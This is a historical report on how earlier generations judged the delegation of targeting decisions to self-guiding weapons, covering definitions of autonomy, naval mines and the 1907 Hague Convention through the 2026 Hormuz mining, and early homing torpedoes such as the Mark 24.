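# How earlier generations judged delegation to self-guiding machines, and what they got wrong

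## What it means to delegate to a self-guiding machine

A self-guiding machine is a device that senses its surroundings and uses what it senses to steer, fire or explode. Navies were laying mines of this kind in the nineteenth century. Homing torpedoes followed in the Second World War, and since the 1980s warships and air-defence batteries have carried computers that can pick out an incoming missile and shoot at it. In each case people delegate a decision to the machine, which then acts without a further human choice at that moment. "Decision" is shorthand here, because a mine's switch settles a matter that a sentry would otherwise have to settle, but does so without weighing anything up.

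Governments and scholars more often speak of "autonomous weapons", but they have never agreed on what the phrase covers. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American practice, applies it to weapons that can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator, but the directive does not cover mines. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, exclude most homing torpedoes and missiles because a person has already chosen their targets. In July 2026, Tan (2026) wrote about the continuing dispute in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. "Self-guiding machine" is a broader term that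 covers all of these weapons. It suits the history better because people who worried about mines in 1907 or torpedoes in 1943 did not use present-day definitions.

### Which part of the attack people hand over

In an attack, a person or machine has to find an object, track it, identify it, choose it, fire at the right moment, steer the weapon and set off the charge. Scharre and Horowitz suggest asking which of these steps a person performs and which a machine performs. The answer differs a good deal from one historical machine to another.

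The crew that lays a sea mine chooses where to put it, but the mine's trigger determines whether it explodes, and therefore which ship it sinks and when, perhaps months after the crew has left.

An influence fuze is a trigger that fires when it senses a nearby target by magnetism, sound, pressure or radio, without touching it. In an anti-aircraft shell, it determines only when the shell bursts, because the gunner has already picked the aircraft and aimed the gun. A similar trigger in a mine determines far more, because nobody has aimed the mine at anything.

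A homing torpedo steers itself towards a signal from its target, such as propeller noise or a returned echo. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and turned towards the sound of a ship's propeller. The submarine crew had already found a ship and fired at it, so the torpedo mostly corrected their aim, though it could in principle turn towards another ship's propeller.

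Air and missile defence systems take over the most from their operators. The two that matter here are Aegis, which the US Navy carries on its ships, and Patriot, which the US Army operates on land. Their radars track objects in the sky. Their computers then apply rules that people wrote beforehand to each object's behaviour to determine whether it is a target and, in some modes, whether to fire. Militaries accept this because missiles can arrive too quickly or in too great a number for a crew to handle. Scharre and Horowitz found that by 2015 at least 30 countries had or were developing defences with a mode in which the computer determines whether to fire.

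How much people have delegated to a machine has little to do with how clever it is. As the same two authors remark, a mine and a toaster both run unsupervised on a simple mechanical switch, but the mine is far more dangerous.

### From manual control to weapons nobody can recall

Under manual control a person aims and fires each shot. In semi-automatic mode the system recommends an attack and fires only if a person approves. In automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it in time. The person's work then becomes what engineers call supervisory control, which means setting goals, watching, and stepping in only when needed. Some weapons go further, and nobody can recall them once they are launched or armed. These include a stone from a sling, a "fire and forget" missile and, usually, an armed mine. Much of the literature describes the same range by the position of the human, who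 is "in the loop" when the machine waits for approval, "on the loop" when the human can only intervene to halt it, and "out of the loop" when the human can neither approve nor halt what it does.

The Department of Defense calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if an operator has selected its target, or a specific group of targets, even when nobody can call the weapon back afterwards. The term is easily confused with semi-automatic mode, which concerns whether a person approves the shot.

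A veto can also come too late. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the crew of a defence system in automatic mode may be unable to stop a wrong shot and able only to prevent the next one. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, does not think a veto is needed at every step. His *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) gives the example of an air-dropped dispenser that scatters 40 small guided charges over a group of vehicles. The charges attack within seconds, so checking each of them would take 40 operators. In his view, a human decision to start a lawful attack is enough, and the machine may complete the sequence.

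That is a reasonable answer to the problem of the 40 charges, but it depends heavily on what the person can foresee at the start. Someone who activates a self-guiding weapon often does not know exactly what it will strike, or when, or where. The ICRC therefore holds that a commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active. Hardly anyone could do this for a weapon that roams widely for hours.

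### Operating limits

Operating limits are the bounds of time, place and target type within which people allow a machine to act. They can narrow a delegation without any change to the sensor. For example, the American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy both attack enemy radars by homing on their signals. The HARM has a range of about 90 kilometres and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes and is useless unless the crew fires it at a radar they already know about. The Harpy flies up to 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres an hour, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to search a wide area for any radar that fits its criteria. Scharre and Horowitz place the two on opposite sides of their definition because of this difference in time and area, even though the sensors need not differ much.

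Limits can also apply to the surroundings or to supervision. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) divides control measures into those that restrict the weapon (its targets, area, running time, and fail-safes that shut it down), those that restrict who else is present, and those that keep a person watching who can intervene. The American CAPTOR, a 1979 mine that held a homing torpedo, shows how much the first two kinds can do without a person watching. It was meant for deep water, its sonar logic ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines would know where the minefields were. Work's assessment that its risk of hitting the wrong vessel is extremely low rests on its design, not on wartime use. The record on land is worse. Armies fenced minefields and put up warning signs, but civilians still died in them. Boulanin and colleagues judge that these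 measures failed, and a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

### How the wrong target gets through

A machine working inside its limits can still attack the wrong thing. Air forces try to prevent this with identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radar station transmits a coded radio signal and a device on a friendly aircraft transmits the expected reply. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the device may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, or the aircraft may be a civilian one without military equipment.

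When identification fails, the result may be fratricide, or friendly fire, which is a mistaken attack on one's own side. People also commit it without machines. Work cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which mistaken identity caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces, and human operators made most of those mistakes.

The crew's trust in the machine can also cause errors. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Boulanin and colleagues pair this bias with the opposite fault, under-trust, in which operators who have seen too many false alarms ignore a correct one. They add that people who have watched an automatic system for hours are slow to take over when it fails.

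How far a crew should trust an alarm depends partly on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the machine senses, which no improvement to the machine will change. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a sensor at a harbour mouth triggers for 90 per cent of enemy submarines and, wrongly, for 5 per cent of other vessels. If 1,000 vessels pass and half are enemy submarines, the sensor triggers correctly 450 times and wrongly 25 times, so about 95 per cent of its alarms are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are enemy submarines, it triggers correctly 9 times and wrongly about 50 times, so about 15 per cent of its alarms are right. In general, with base rate b, detection rate h and false-alarm rate f, the share of correct alarms is bh / (bh + (1 − b)f). A test with many enemy submarines would therefore make the sensor look excellent, even though most of its alarms would be wrong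 where submarines are rare. Patriot crews faced the same problem in 2003.

### Scoring a past judgement

To judge an old fear fairly, we need to ask who, if anyone, voiced it before the machine came into use, whether the harm happened, and whether it happened in the way that person predicted. The speaker matters because an inventor with a contract to win and a diplomat who had never seen the mechanism had different motives and knowledge. The cause of the harm matters because it determines which precaution would have helped. Someone who feared a faulty mechanism would have asked for more testing, which would not have stopped a crew from misreading a display. The Department of Defense lists many possible causes of failure, including human error, malfunction, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

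The answers give four verdicts.

| Verdict | Voiced before use? | Did the harm happen? | By the predicted route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed fear | Yes | Yes | Roughly, yes |
| Misplaced fear | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unfounded fear | Yes | No, or hardly | Does not arise |
| Unvoiced failure | Not in public or in any surviving record | Yes | Does not arise |

The same questions apply to promises, with a benefit in place of the harm. In both cases the scorer needs to compare the machine with what it replaced, since a weapon that sometimes kills bystanders may have replaced one that killed more. According to Work's figures, half of the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet from the point of aim.

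The column about routes is the hardest to fill in, because investigators disagree about causes. In 1988 the Aegis-equipped cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Boulanin and colleagues cite the case as an example of too little trust in the machine. Work blames the mental overload of commanders who were facing several threats at once. An earlier fear that crews would be overwhelmed therefore counts as confirmed on Work's account but misplaced on the other.

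### Where the scoring can go wrong

Hindsight makes vague warnings look precise. Once a reader knows how an accident happened, a loose remark about "machines out of control" starts to seem like a prediction of it, and the many remarks that never came true are forgotten. The best protection is to establish exactly what the person said, and when, before looking at what happened.

Secrecy also distorts the record. A new fuze or torpedo is most useful while the enemy does not know about it, so in wartime any argument about its dangers took place inside navies and laboratories. Outsiders had not heard of the weapon and so could not fear it. The label "unvoiced" is therefore always provisional, because a single memorandum from an archive could show that someone had feared the failure beforehand, which would make it a confirmed fear.

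Some warnings also prevent the harm they predict. In the years after the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed LOCAAS, a small missile designed to fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles, or more if the area was closer, for mobile missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Work reports that Pentagon leaders thought the risk of attacking the wrong target was too high, and that a radio link to keep a person in control would have added cost and new weaknesses. Nobody came to harm, but that doesn't show the fears were unfounded. The ICRC similarly credits whole treaties, such as the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding lasers, with preventing suffering before the weapons spread. It may be right, though there would also have been no victims if armies had little interest in the weapons. A fear should be called unfounded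 only if people used the machine widely and the harm did not appear. Fears about a machine that never went into service should get no verdict.

Accidents are also overrepresented in the surviving evidence. A mistaken shootdown leads to an inquiry, testimony and a published report, but a battery that correctly holds its fire may leave only a log entry. Nobody can work out a failure rate without counting the correct decisions too. Even so, Work maintains that weapons with autonomous functions have been "used safely and reliably in combat for eight decades". He gives no count of uses, and Boulanin and colleagues record two fratricides by Patriot batteries in 2003 alone. His claim also concerns American weapons under a policy that excludes mines. The ICRC, which includes mines, finds that their use had unacceptable humanitarian consequences.

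## Naval mines and the Hague Convention of 1907

In 1907 governments met at The Hague and tried to regulate sea mines by treaty. The usual kind at the time was a buoyant metal case full of explosive, tied by a cable to a weight on the seabed. The crew laying it set the cable's length so that the case floated a few metres down, out of sight but within reach of a ship's hull. Many designs had soft metal horns on the case. When a hull bent one, a glass tube inside broke and spilled acid into a battery, whose current set off the charge. Other designs had a percussion primer, which needed only a hard knock.

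Diplomats called this an automatic contact mine to distinguish it from an observation mine, which sat off a coast at the end of an electric wire. A watcher on shore set off the observation mine by closing the circuit when an enemy ship was over it, so the decision to fire stayed with a person. According to the British lawyer Higgins, in *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*, observation mines were harmless to peaceful shipping, and the 1907 conference did not restrict them. They were not quite harmless, since a watcher could misjudge a ship, but the danger ended when the watcher left.

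Contact mines worked in the dark, in fog and far from land, and they needed no wire to detonate them. (During the American Civil War, the whole Confederacy had about four miles of insulated copper wire.) They were also cheap, which appealed to countries with weak navies. But a fishing boat could set one off as easily as a battleship could, and few of the ships in a busy shipping lane were enemy warships.

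### Objections in the American Civil War

Officers had argued about hidden explosives long before the conference. Gabriel Rains, later a Confederate general, began experimenting with mines, then called "torpedoes", in 1839. According to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *Explosives Advanced by Gabriel Rains during the Civil War* (2016), many officers in both Civil War armies thought mines were an improper way to fight.

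The quarrel began in May 1862, when the Confederates abandoned Yorktown, Virginia, and left buried shells that exploded underfoot. *Danger in the Path*, an 1890s article in the Brunswick Times, reprints the letters that followed. The Union commander, George McClellan, called the practice "murderous and barbarous" because his men had found shells near wells and telegraph offices and in barrels of flour. He put his losses at four or five killed and perhaps a dozen wounded, and said he would make prisoners dig up the remaining shells at their own peril. James Longstreet, Rains's Confederate superior, ordered him to stop because he did not consider the practice "a proper or effective method of war". Another Confederate general, D. H. Hill, thought any means of destroying the enemy was lawful.

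Rains answered that his shells were no different from ambushes and concealed guns. He also compared a field of them to a line of human pickets, according to Invention & Technology's *The Infernal Machine*. The comparison suits his purposes because the shell does replace a sentry, but unlike a shell, a sentry can recognise a farmer or a man who is surrendering. Rains partly conceded this, since he wanted shells that soldiers could arm and disarm, with a sentinel posted beside them.

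George Randolph, the Confederate secretary of war, settled the matter in a note preserved in the war's official records under *Peninsular Campaign* (Randolph, 1862). Randolph allowed soldiers to bury shells in a road to check a pursuit, or in a parapet to repel an assault, but not merely to kill a few of the enemy. He considered mines in rivers and harbours clearly admissible because they drove off fleets. He suggested that Rains might move to the river defences, and in 1864 Rains became head of a new Torpedo Bureau. Randolph's rule depends entirely on what the person laying the mine intends, so it doesn't protect someone who later treads on it.

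Naval officers also had qualms. According to the popular history site Weapons and Warfare, the Union admiral David Farragut thought mines unworthy of a "chivalrous nation", and the Confederate lieutenant Isaac Brown, whose mine sank the Union ironclad *Cairo* in December 1862, compared himself to a schoolboy whose prank had turned out worse than he expected. But a person fired that mine electrically, so concealment seems to have troubled these men more than the absence of a human decision.

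Union and Confederate officers said little about mines that drifted or outlasted the battle, though both happened. Confederate mines sank about 35 ships, including three Confederate vessels that hit mines that had broken loose. Farragut's fleet forced its way into Mobile Bay in August 1864. Many, but not all, of the mines there had gone dead from long soaking. The Civil War Monitor's *The Consequences of Damning the Torpedoes* records that mines sank the Union monitors *Milwaukee* and *Osage* there in March 1865, after crews had swept the bay repeatedly.

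### Drifting mines in the Yellow Sea

Russia and Japan went to war in 1904 and laid some 3,000 to 5,000 mines in and around Port Arthur, the Russian naval base in Manchuria. A US Navy memorandum attached to the Department of State's *The Secretary of State to the French Chargé d’Affaires* (1906) gives the figure and describes how the mines broke loose. Their mooring chains rusted through or wore away in the constantly moving water, especially during winter storms. If a chain broke close to the mine, the mine rose to the surface, where a lookout could spot it in calm weather. If the chain broke near the seabed, its weight held the mine just below the surface, where nobody could see it.

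Ships reported the positions of 100 to 150 drifting mines to ports on the China coast, a small fraction of those adrift. In September 1905 an American squadron passed about five miles off the Shantung Promontory. An hour later a merchant steamer on the same course hit a mine and sank in ten minutes, killing 16 people.

The memorandum lists 19 ships that drifting mines destroyed between 1904 and 1906. Seven were Japanese or Russian. The other twelve were neutral: five Chinese, four British, two German and one American. At least three of the 19 sank in 1906, after the war had ended.

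That list leaves out most of the small craft. In 1907 the Chinese delegation told the conference at The Hague that coasting vessels, fishing boats, junks and sampans had disappeared with all hands, and that an estimated five to six hundred Chinese had died. China was still equipping coastal vessels with gear to lift and destroy mines. Higgins prints the statement in full, and The Press' *The Peace Conference* (1907) printed a cabled version for readers in New Zealand. The figure can only be rough, because no one survived from the boats that disappeared.

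The U.S. Navy Department did not want a complete ban, since mines were a cheap way to defend a long coastline. Truman Newberry, the acting secretary of the navy, remarked that people usually attack new weapons on humanitarian grounds and then accept them. (Captain Mahan, an American delegate to the 1899 peace conference, had made much the same argument there when he defended gas shells by noting that navies now used torpedoes without scruple.) But Newberry also held that no navy had a right to seek its own safety by endangering neutrals who could not protect themselves. Making the guilty country pay would not solve the problem, because nobody could prove whose mine had sunk a particular ship. He thought navies had to build a mine that became harmless when it broke loose.

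### The debate at The Hague

Forty-four delegations took part in the 1907 conference, and Britain made the strictest proposal. Its draft would have banned all unanchored mines, moored mines that stayed live after breaking loose, and the use of mines to blockade commerce. Belligerents could have laid mines only in their own or the enemy's territorial waters, or up to ten miles off fortified naval ports, and would have had to clear their own waters after the war. Captain Ottley, speaking for Britain, pointed out that relatively few ships used the China seas, and that the same number of mines near Dover, Gibraltar or the entrance to the Baltic would have caused a series of catastrophes.

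Ottley's argument was sound, but it also suited Britain, which had the largest navy and merchant fleet in the world and so stood to gain from limits on a weapon that favored weaker opponents. The Italian delegate, Captain Castiglia, asked for some latitude, arguing that a mine dropped astern might be the last hope of a weaker ship fleeing a stronger one. Italy's amendment allowed floating mines provided that they became harmless within an hour, and Britain accepted the idea.

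The German delegates resisted the geographical limits. Admiral Siegel argued that a blockading squadron might lie 20 miles or more offshore, beyond the reach of mines in territorial waters. He also thought a one-hour limit would make floating mines useless to a weak force in flight. His colleague Baron Marschall von Bieberstein was more conciliatory and offered a five-year ban on floating mines. Marschall mainly objected to rules that a navy could not keep in an emergency, because breaking them would discredit the whole law. He preferred to rely on conscience, good sense and a sense of duty, and vouched for the officers of the German navy.

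The Spectator (1907) was unimpressed by Marschall's assurance that Germany would use mines only in case of imperative necessity, and found "a world of significance" in it. Higgins objected that no state relies on conscience to prevent theft and murder at home. Marschall had a point about rules that a losing navy will not obey, but if navies were instead left to their consciences, neutrals could not check whether anyone was following them.

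For a while Britain seemed to be winning. In August a cable in the Timaru Herald's *The Hague Convention* (1907) reported that the committee's votes generally favoured the British views. But the majorities, which Higgins lists, were thin, and the committee eventually kept only the articles that more than half of the delegates had voted for.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Absent | Result |
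|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban floating mines for five years (Germany) | 15 | 9 | 14 | 6 | Inconclusive; the one-hour rule passed instead |
| Keep moored mines inside territorial waters | 15 | 11 | 10 | 8 | Carried, then dropped |
| Allow moored mines only to defend one's own coast (Colombia) | 16 | 15 | 6 | 7 | Failed |
| Set a deadline for replacing old mines (Britain) | 17 | 9 | 10 | 8 | Dropped |
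| Ban mining solely to intercept commerce | 33 | 0 | 3 | 7 | Adopted; Germany reserved its vote |

The limits on where navies could lay mines disappeared in two steps. An early draft let belligerents lay moored mines outside territorial waters, within the "sphere of their immediate activity", if the mines became harmless within two hours of being abandoned. Sir Ernest Satow, the chief British spokesman on the question, thought the two-hour condition was impracticable and the permission an invitation to strew the high seas with mines. He persuaded the committee to delete the permission by 28 votes to none. The articles confining mines to coastal waters then failed to win an absolute majority and were dropped. As a result, the text did not restrict where a navy could lay moored mines.

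Other proposals also failed. The Dutch wanted to keep straits open and to make whoever laid a mine compensate its neutral victims, but neither idea reached the final text. The Colombian delegate, M. Triana, spoke of the horror of brave men killed by "a murderous agent laid by an absent enemy", which is closer to an objection to delegation itself than anything from the Civil War. His amendment received more votes for than against, but it still failed.

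Satow voted for the Convention and then said publicly that it did not solve the problem. He warned that neutral ships would inevitably run great risks in any future naval war, and that the loss of a large neutral liner could bring its country into the war.

### What the Convention required

The first article of the final text, *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907; University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), sets three technical rules. An unanchored contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. A moored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. A torpedo must become harmless when it has missed its target.

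All three rules limit how long a machine may act on its own. The one-hour rule sets a fixed time. The rule for moored mines allows a mine to kill only in the place somebody chose for it, and it must become harmless once it leaves. Engineers could meet this requirement with a switch that the pull of the cable held in the armed position. The torpedo rule dates from a time when torpedoes ran straight, so "missed" had a plain meaning. It is harder to apply to a weapon that can turn round and search again, or to mines that release a homing torpedo.

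Article 2 forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports "with the sole object of intercepting commercial shipping". The word "sole" makes the ban easy to evade because, as Higgins observed, a belligerent need only claim another purpose, and a minefield off a port will nearly always have one. France and Germany still declined to accept the article.

The remaining duties fall on those who lay the mines. Belligerents must take every possible precaution for peaceful shipping and do their utmost to make moored mines harmless within a limited time. When they stop watching a minefield, they must tell shipowners where the danger zone is as soon as "military exigencies" permit. After the war, each side must remove its own mines and tell the other the positions of any it moored off the other's coast. Neutrals that mine their own waters must warn shipping in advance.

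Two further articles weakened these rules. Article 6 let countries with older mines keep using them while they converted their stocks "as soon as possible", and the conference had refused to set a deadline. Higgins thought this article in effect cancelled the technical rules. Article 7 applied the Convention only if every belligerent in a war was a party to it, so one outsider on either side would release all the others. Russia and China never signed, though Chinese deaths from mines had done much to bring the subject before the delegates.

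The Convention came into force in January 1910 for seven years, and continued afterwards unless a country withdrew. The parties promised to reopen the question six months before the seven years were up. That date fell in July 1916, during the First World War, and the third peace conference never met.

### The rules in two world wars

Germany began mining the open sea almost as soon as Britain entered the First World War. On 5 August 1914 the *Königin Luise* laid mines off the coast of Suffolk, and the next morning the British cruiser *Amphion* struck one and sank. The Convention did not restrict where the German ship could lay mines. It also did not strictly apply, because Article 7 required every belligerent to be a party, and Russia, already at war with Germany, was not. For the same reason, the Convention has not formally bound the combatants in any war since 1907.

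Neutral countries lost far more ships than in 1904 to 1906, though the totals usually combine mines with submarine attacks. Neutral Norway lost more than 800 merchant ships and about 2,000 sailors, mostly to submarines. British records separate the causes and list about 260 merchant ships lost to mines. After the armistice, the Allies divided mine clearance through an international committee, and Britain alone took on about 40,000 square miles of sea. The victors carried out the clearance duty in Article 5 fairly well, whether or not the treaty bound them.

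The United States and Britain, the two countries that had argued hardest for neutral rights, created the largest minefield of the war. During 1918 their navies laid about 70,000 mines, more than 56,000 of them American, across the North Sea between Orkney and Norway to keep German submarines out of the Atlantic. Most of the barrage was in the kind of open water from which Satow had wanted to exclude mines. Historians credit it with sinking at least four submarines, and perhaps as many as eight.

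The American mine had a long copper wire, or antenna, above the case. If a submarine's steel hull touched the copper, the two metals and the seawater between them acted as a weak battery, and the current tripped a relay that fired the charge. One mine could therefore cover a much greater depth of water than a mine with horns. But the relay had to be sensitive enough to respond to a very small current, so stray currents could trip it too. Several per cent of the mines blew up on their own soon after crews laid them, and the rate was much higher in some batches. Even at 4 per cent, more than 2,200 of the mines the Americans laid would have exploded with no submarine present.

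The same mine had a pressure switch meant to disarm it if it floated up towards the surface. Newberry had said in 1906 that navies could certainly build mines that went dead when adrift, and this mass-produced mine was designed to do this. The switch did not make the minefield safe to clear. American crews spent much of 1919 sweeping it, and eleven men died.

By then, engineers had begun to build mines that the treaty's wording did not cover. Britain laid a few magnetic mines off the Belgian coast in 1918, and Germany used them in quantity from 1939. A magnetic mine can lie on the bottom in shallow water. A steel ship passing overhead disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and a needle or coil in the mine detects the change and fires the charge. Later influence mines detected engine noise or the drop in water pressure beneath a moving hull. None of these are "automatic contact" mines, because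 they fire without being touched, and the rule about broken moorings does not apply to those laid without moorings.

The delegates of 1907 had named a particular mechanism instead of what they objected to, a weapon that nobody was watching and that could not tell ships apart. (Delegates at the 2026 United Nations talks on autonomous weapons face a similar choice of words.) The San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of the law of naval warfare by legal and naval experts, partly corrects this by covering mines more broadly, and it keeps much of the substance of 1907. The manual is not a treaty, but many now regard its rules on mines as a fair account of countries' legal obligations.

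### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Iran used small boats to mine the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026, soon after its war with the United States began. By April it could not find all the mines, according to American officials quoted in The Week's *Strait of Hormuz opening delayed because Iran can't find its own mines*, which relays New York Times reporting. The officials said that Iran had kept no systematic record of where it laid the mines and that some had drifted. They had reason to make an enemy look careless, and were themselves unsure how many mines there were, or where. Still, their account is plausible, because crews working hastily from small boats under air attack would struggle to keep a good chart.

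At the end of June, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, estimated that about 80 mines were in the historic lanes of the Strait of Hormuz, according to *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz's Shipping Lanes* (Wittels, Smith and Longley, 2026). Iran has never confirmed a number or given positions. Chatham House's *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (2026) identifies most of them as Maham 3 and Maham 7 mines, whose design deflects minehunters' sonar. It estimates that Iran had 5,000 to 6,000 mines before the war, so those 80 were under 2 per cent of that stock.

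The mines were enough to close the central channel. Ships moved to two narrow routes along the Iranian and Omani coasts, and traffic fell from around 125 ships a day to about 25, although Iranian attacks and the threat of seizure also kept ships away. Between 500 and 600 vessels were stuck in the Persian Gulf. The US Navy had described the route along the Omani coast as free of mines, but even that route was in doubt after Pakistan reported a mine near Oman in June.

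Iran did part of what the 1907 rules require. It declared a hazardous area over the shipping lanes and warned vessels about mines. An interim peace agreement in June also appeared to make Iran responsible for removing them, much as Article 5 would. But that duty assumes that whoever laid the mines knows where they are. As early as 1906, when others wanted an exception for fleeing ships, Newberry questioned whether it was wise to lay mines without knowing their exact position.

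The Convention gives a neutral shipowner little to rely on here. The US Department of Defense's *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) lists Persia (now Iran) and the United States as signatories, but a signature without ratification does not make a country a party. According to published descriptions, the Maham mines have magnetic and acoustic sensors, so the term "automatic contact" would not cover them either. If accused of mining the strait solely to stop trade, Iran could point to the American warships nearby.

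In late August President Trump announced that the navy had removed or detonated every mine in the strait's international waters. The shipping news site gCaptain reported a narrower claim by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, that American forces had cleared the recognised shipping lanes after months of work. That same week the Joint Maritime Information Center, which issues warnings to merchant ships, said that drifting or uncharted mines remained a risk in and near those lanes, and kept its overall threat rating at "severe". Five months after boats had laid the mines over a few weeks, the authorities still could not tell captains that the whole strait was safe.

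### The verdicts on mines

Contact mines went on killing neutral sailors, as Newberry and Satow had feared, and in the way they had described. Their prediction took no great foresight, since they were extrapolating from a disaster that was still going on. Chinese deaths had already made the danger plain, but the conference failed to act because the larger navies could not agree on limits.

Satow's prediction about the liner is harder to classify, but as a forecast that mines would lead to war, it was a misplaced fear. In November 1939 the Dutch liner *Simon Bolivar* struck German mines off Harwich and sank, killing more than 80 people. The Netherlands stayed neutral until Germany invaded it six months later. Anger over losses at sea had helped bring the United States into the First World War in 1917, but submarine crews had caused most of those losses by choosing to fire.

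Nobody in Higgins's account of the 1907 debate mentions mines that explode too readily, or triggers that need no contact, so both provisionally count as failures that nobody raised. The delegates worried about mines that stayed armed too long, but they took the trigger for granted. A naval engineer of the time may well have been aware of both problems.

This report does not rate most of the Civil War objections as right or wrong, because calling a weapon dishonourable is a moral judgment rather than a prediction. Newberry did make a prediction when he remarked that people attack new weapons and then accept them. It has held for sea mines, which remain lawful and which navies still stock. It eventually failed for land mines, with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

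Marschall's assurance that conscience would restrain naval officers failed within two days of Britain's entry into the war, and the British and American navies later disregarded that restraint on a far larger scale when they mined the North Sea. Rains had promised that no soldier would march over mined ground and that a few men with mines could stop an army, but Farragut's fleet sailed over his mines at Mobile Bay. In the Strait of Hormuz, however, about 80 mines closed a channel that had carried more than a hundred ships a day, and neither Chatham House nor gCaptain reports that any ship hit one.

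## Homing torpedoes

In 1866, when mines were still called torpedoes, Robert Whitehead, an English engineer running a factory in Austria, built a torpedo that propelled itself. A compressed-air engine drove it underwater, and a secret mechanism held it at a set depth. Around the turn of the century, a gyroscope, a spinning wheel that resists changes in direction, began to hold it on course as well. The torpedo could sense its own depth and heading but not its target, so it missed any ship that had changed course in time.

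The moral complaint about the torpedo was that it struck unseen. The best-known version comes from the British admiral Arthur Wilson, who is supposed to have called submarines, the craft best suited to the weapon, "underhand, unfair and damned un-English" in about 1901. Like the Civil War complaints about mines, this was an objection to concealment and had little to do with steering by gyroscope.

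In the 1880s the French admiral Théophile Aube and his followers argued that swarms of cheap torpedo boats would make the battleship obsolete. *Torpedoes and Their Impact on Naval Warfare* (Burke, 2017) argues that the torpedo ended the close blockade, in which warships waited just outside an enemy's harbour, before anyone had used torpedoes in a large war. But navies built destroyers and kept building battleships until the 1940s.

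### Torpedoes that turned back

A torpedo that steers itself can steer back to the ship that fired it. In 1879 the Peruvian ironclad *Huáscar* launched a torpedo at Chilean ships off Antofagasta. An operator controlled it through a wire, but it turned round and headed for the *Huáscar*. By the usual account, an officer jumped into the sea and pushed it aside.

The American submarine USS *Tang* was less lucky. On the night of 24 October 1944 she was attacking a damaged transport in the Formosa Strait. Her crew had spent about an hour inspecting the gyroscopes of her last two torpedoes and checking that the steering gear moved freely. One ran straight. The other turned sharply left as it came out of the tube, circled tightly back and hit *Tang* near the stern about 20 seconds after firing. Nine men survived. The Navy's damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, available from the online library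 ibiblio, cites evidence that USS *Tullibee* had sunk herself in the same way that March. *Tang*'s crew had little reason to distrust their torpedoes. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, 22 of the other 23 she fired on that patrol hit enemy ships.

As a safeguard, a small propeller in the exploder turned as water flowed past and armed the charge only after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds, of travel. The propeller measured how far the torpedo had travelled, which equals its distance from the submarine only if it runs straight. A device to stop circular runs was still under development when the damage report appeared after the war.

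These torpedoes had no homing system and came back because their steering failed. A homing torpedo could also turn back towards the firing ship while working correctly, if that ship was the loudest thing nearby.

### How the Mark 24 steered

In late 1941 the US Navy asked the National Defense Research Committee, a body of civilian scientists, whether an aircraft could drop a small torpedo that would find a submerged submarine by sound. German submarines were sinking merchant ships in the Atlantic faster than aircraft could stop them. The scientists met at Harvard on 10 December, and two teams, one at Harvard and one at Bell Telephone Laboratories, built rival versions while sharing what they learned. Their work produced the Mark 24 torpedo, also known as Fido. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* describes it in detail.

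The torpedo was seven feet long, weighed 680 pounds and carried 92 pounds of explosive, enough to cripple a submarine and perhaps force it to the surface. An electric motor drove it at 12 knots for about ten minutes. Once in the water, it settled at a fixed depth and circled until it picked up a strong enough sound.

Four hydrophones, or underwater microphones, sat round the middle of the body, on the left, right, top and bottom. The torpedo's own body blocked some of the sound coming from the far side, so a propeller to the right produced a stronger signal in the right-hand hydrophone. A circuit converted the two signals to steady voltages and subtracted one from the other. The difference drove a motor that moved the rudder towards the louder side. In Bell's version the rudder's angle was proportional to the difference:

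rudder angle = k × (right signal − left signal)

Here k is a constant, and a positive angle means a turn to the right. As the nose turned towards the source, the two signals became equal and the rudder returned to the centre. The same arrangement compared the top and bottom signals to move the horizontal rudders, while a depth gauge and a pendulum kept the dive under control. Harvard found that a cruder system, which turned the rudder fully to one side or the other, worked just as well.

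This circuit does not distinguish a German propeller from a British one. Jolie (1978), in *A Brief History of U.S. Navy Torpedo Development*, writes that the war's homing weapons "indiscriminately attacked the source" of whatever sound they picked up.

### Physical limits in place of recognition

Because the torpedo could not distinguish friendly vessels from enemy ones, its designers looked for measurable differences in where each was likely to be. The most important was depth. If the Mark 24 rose above about 40 feet, the depth control took over from the hydrophones and brought it back down. The torpedo therefore could not attack ships on the surface, however loud they were. It could not attack surfaced U-boats either, so the crew had to use another weapon against a boat that stayed up to fight.

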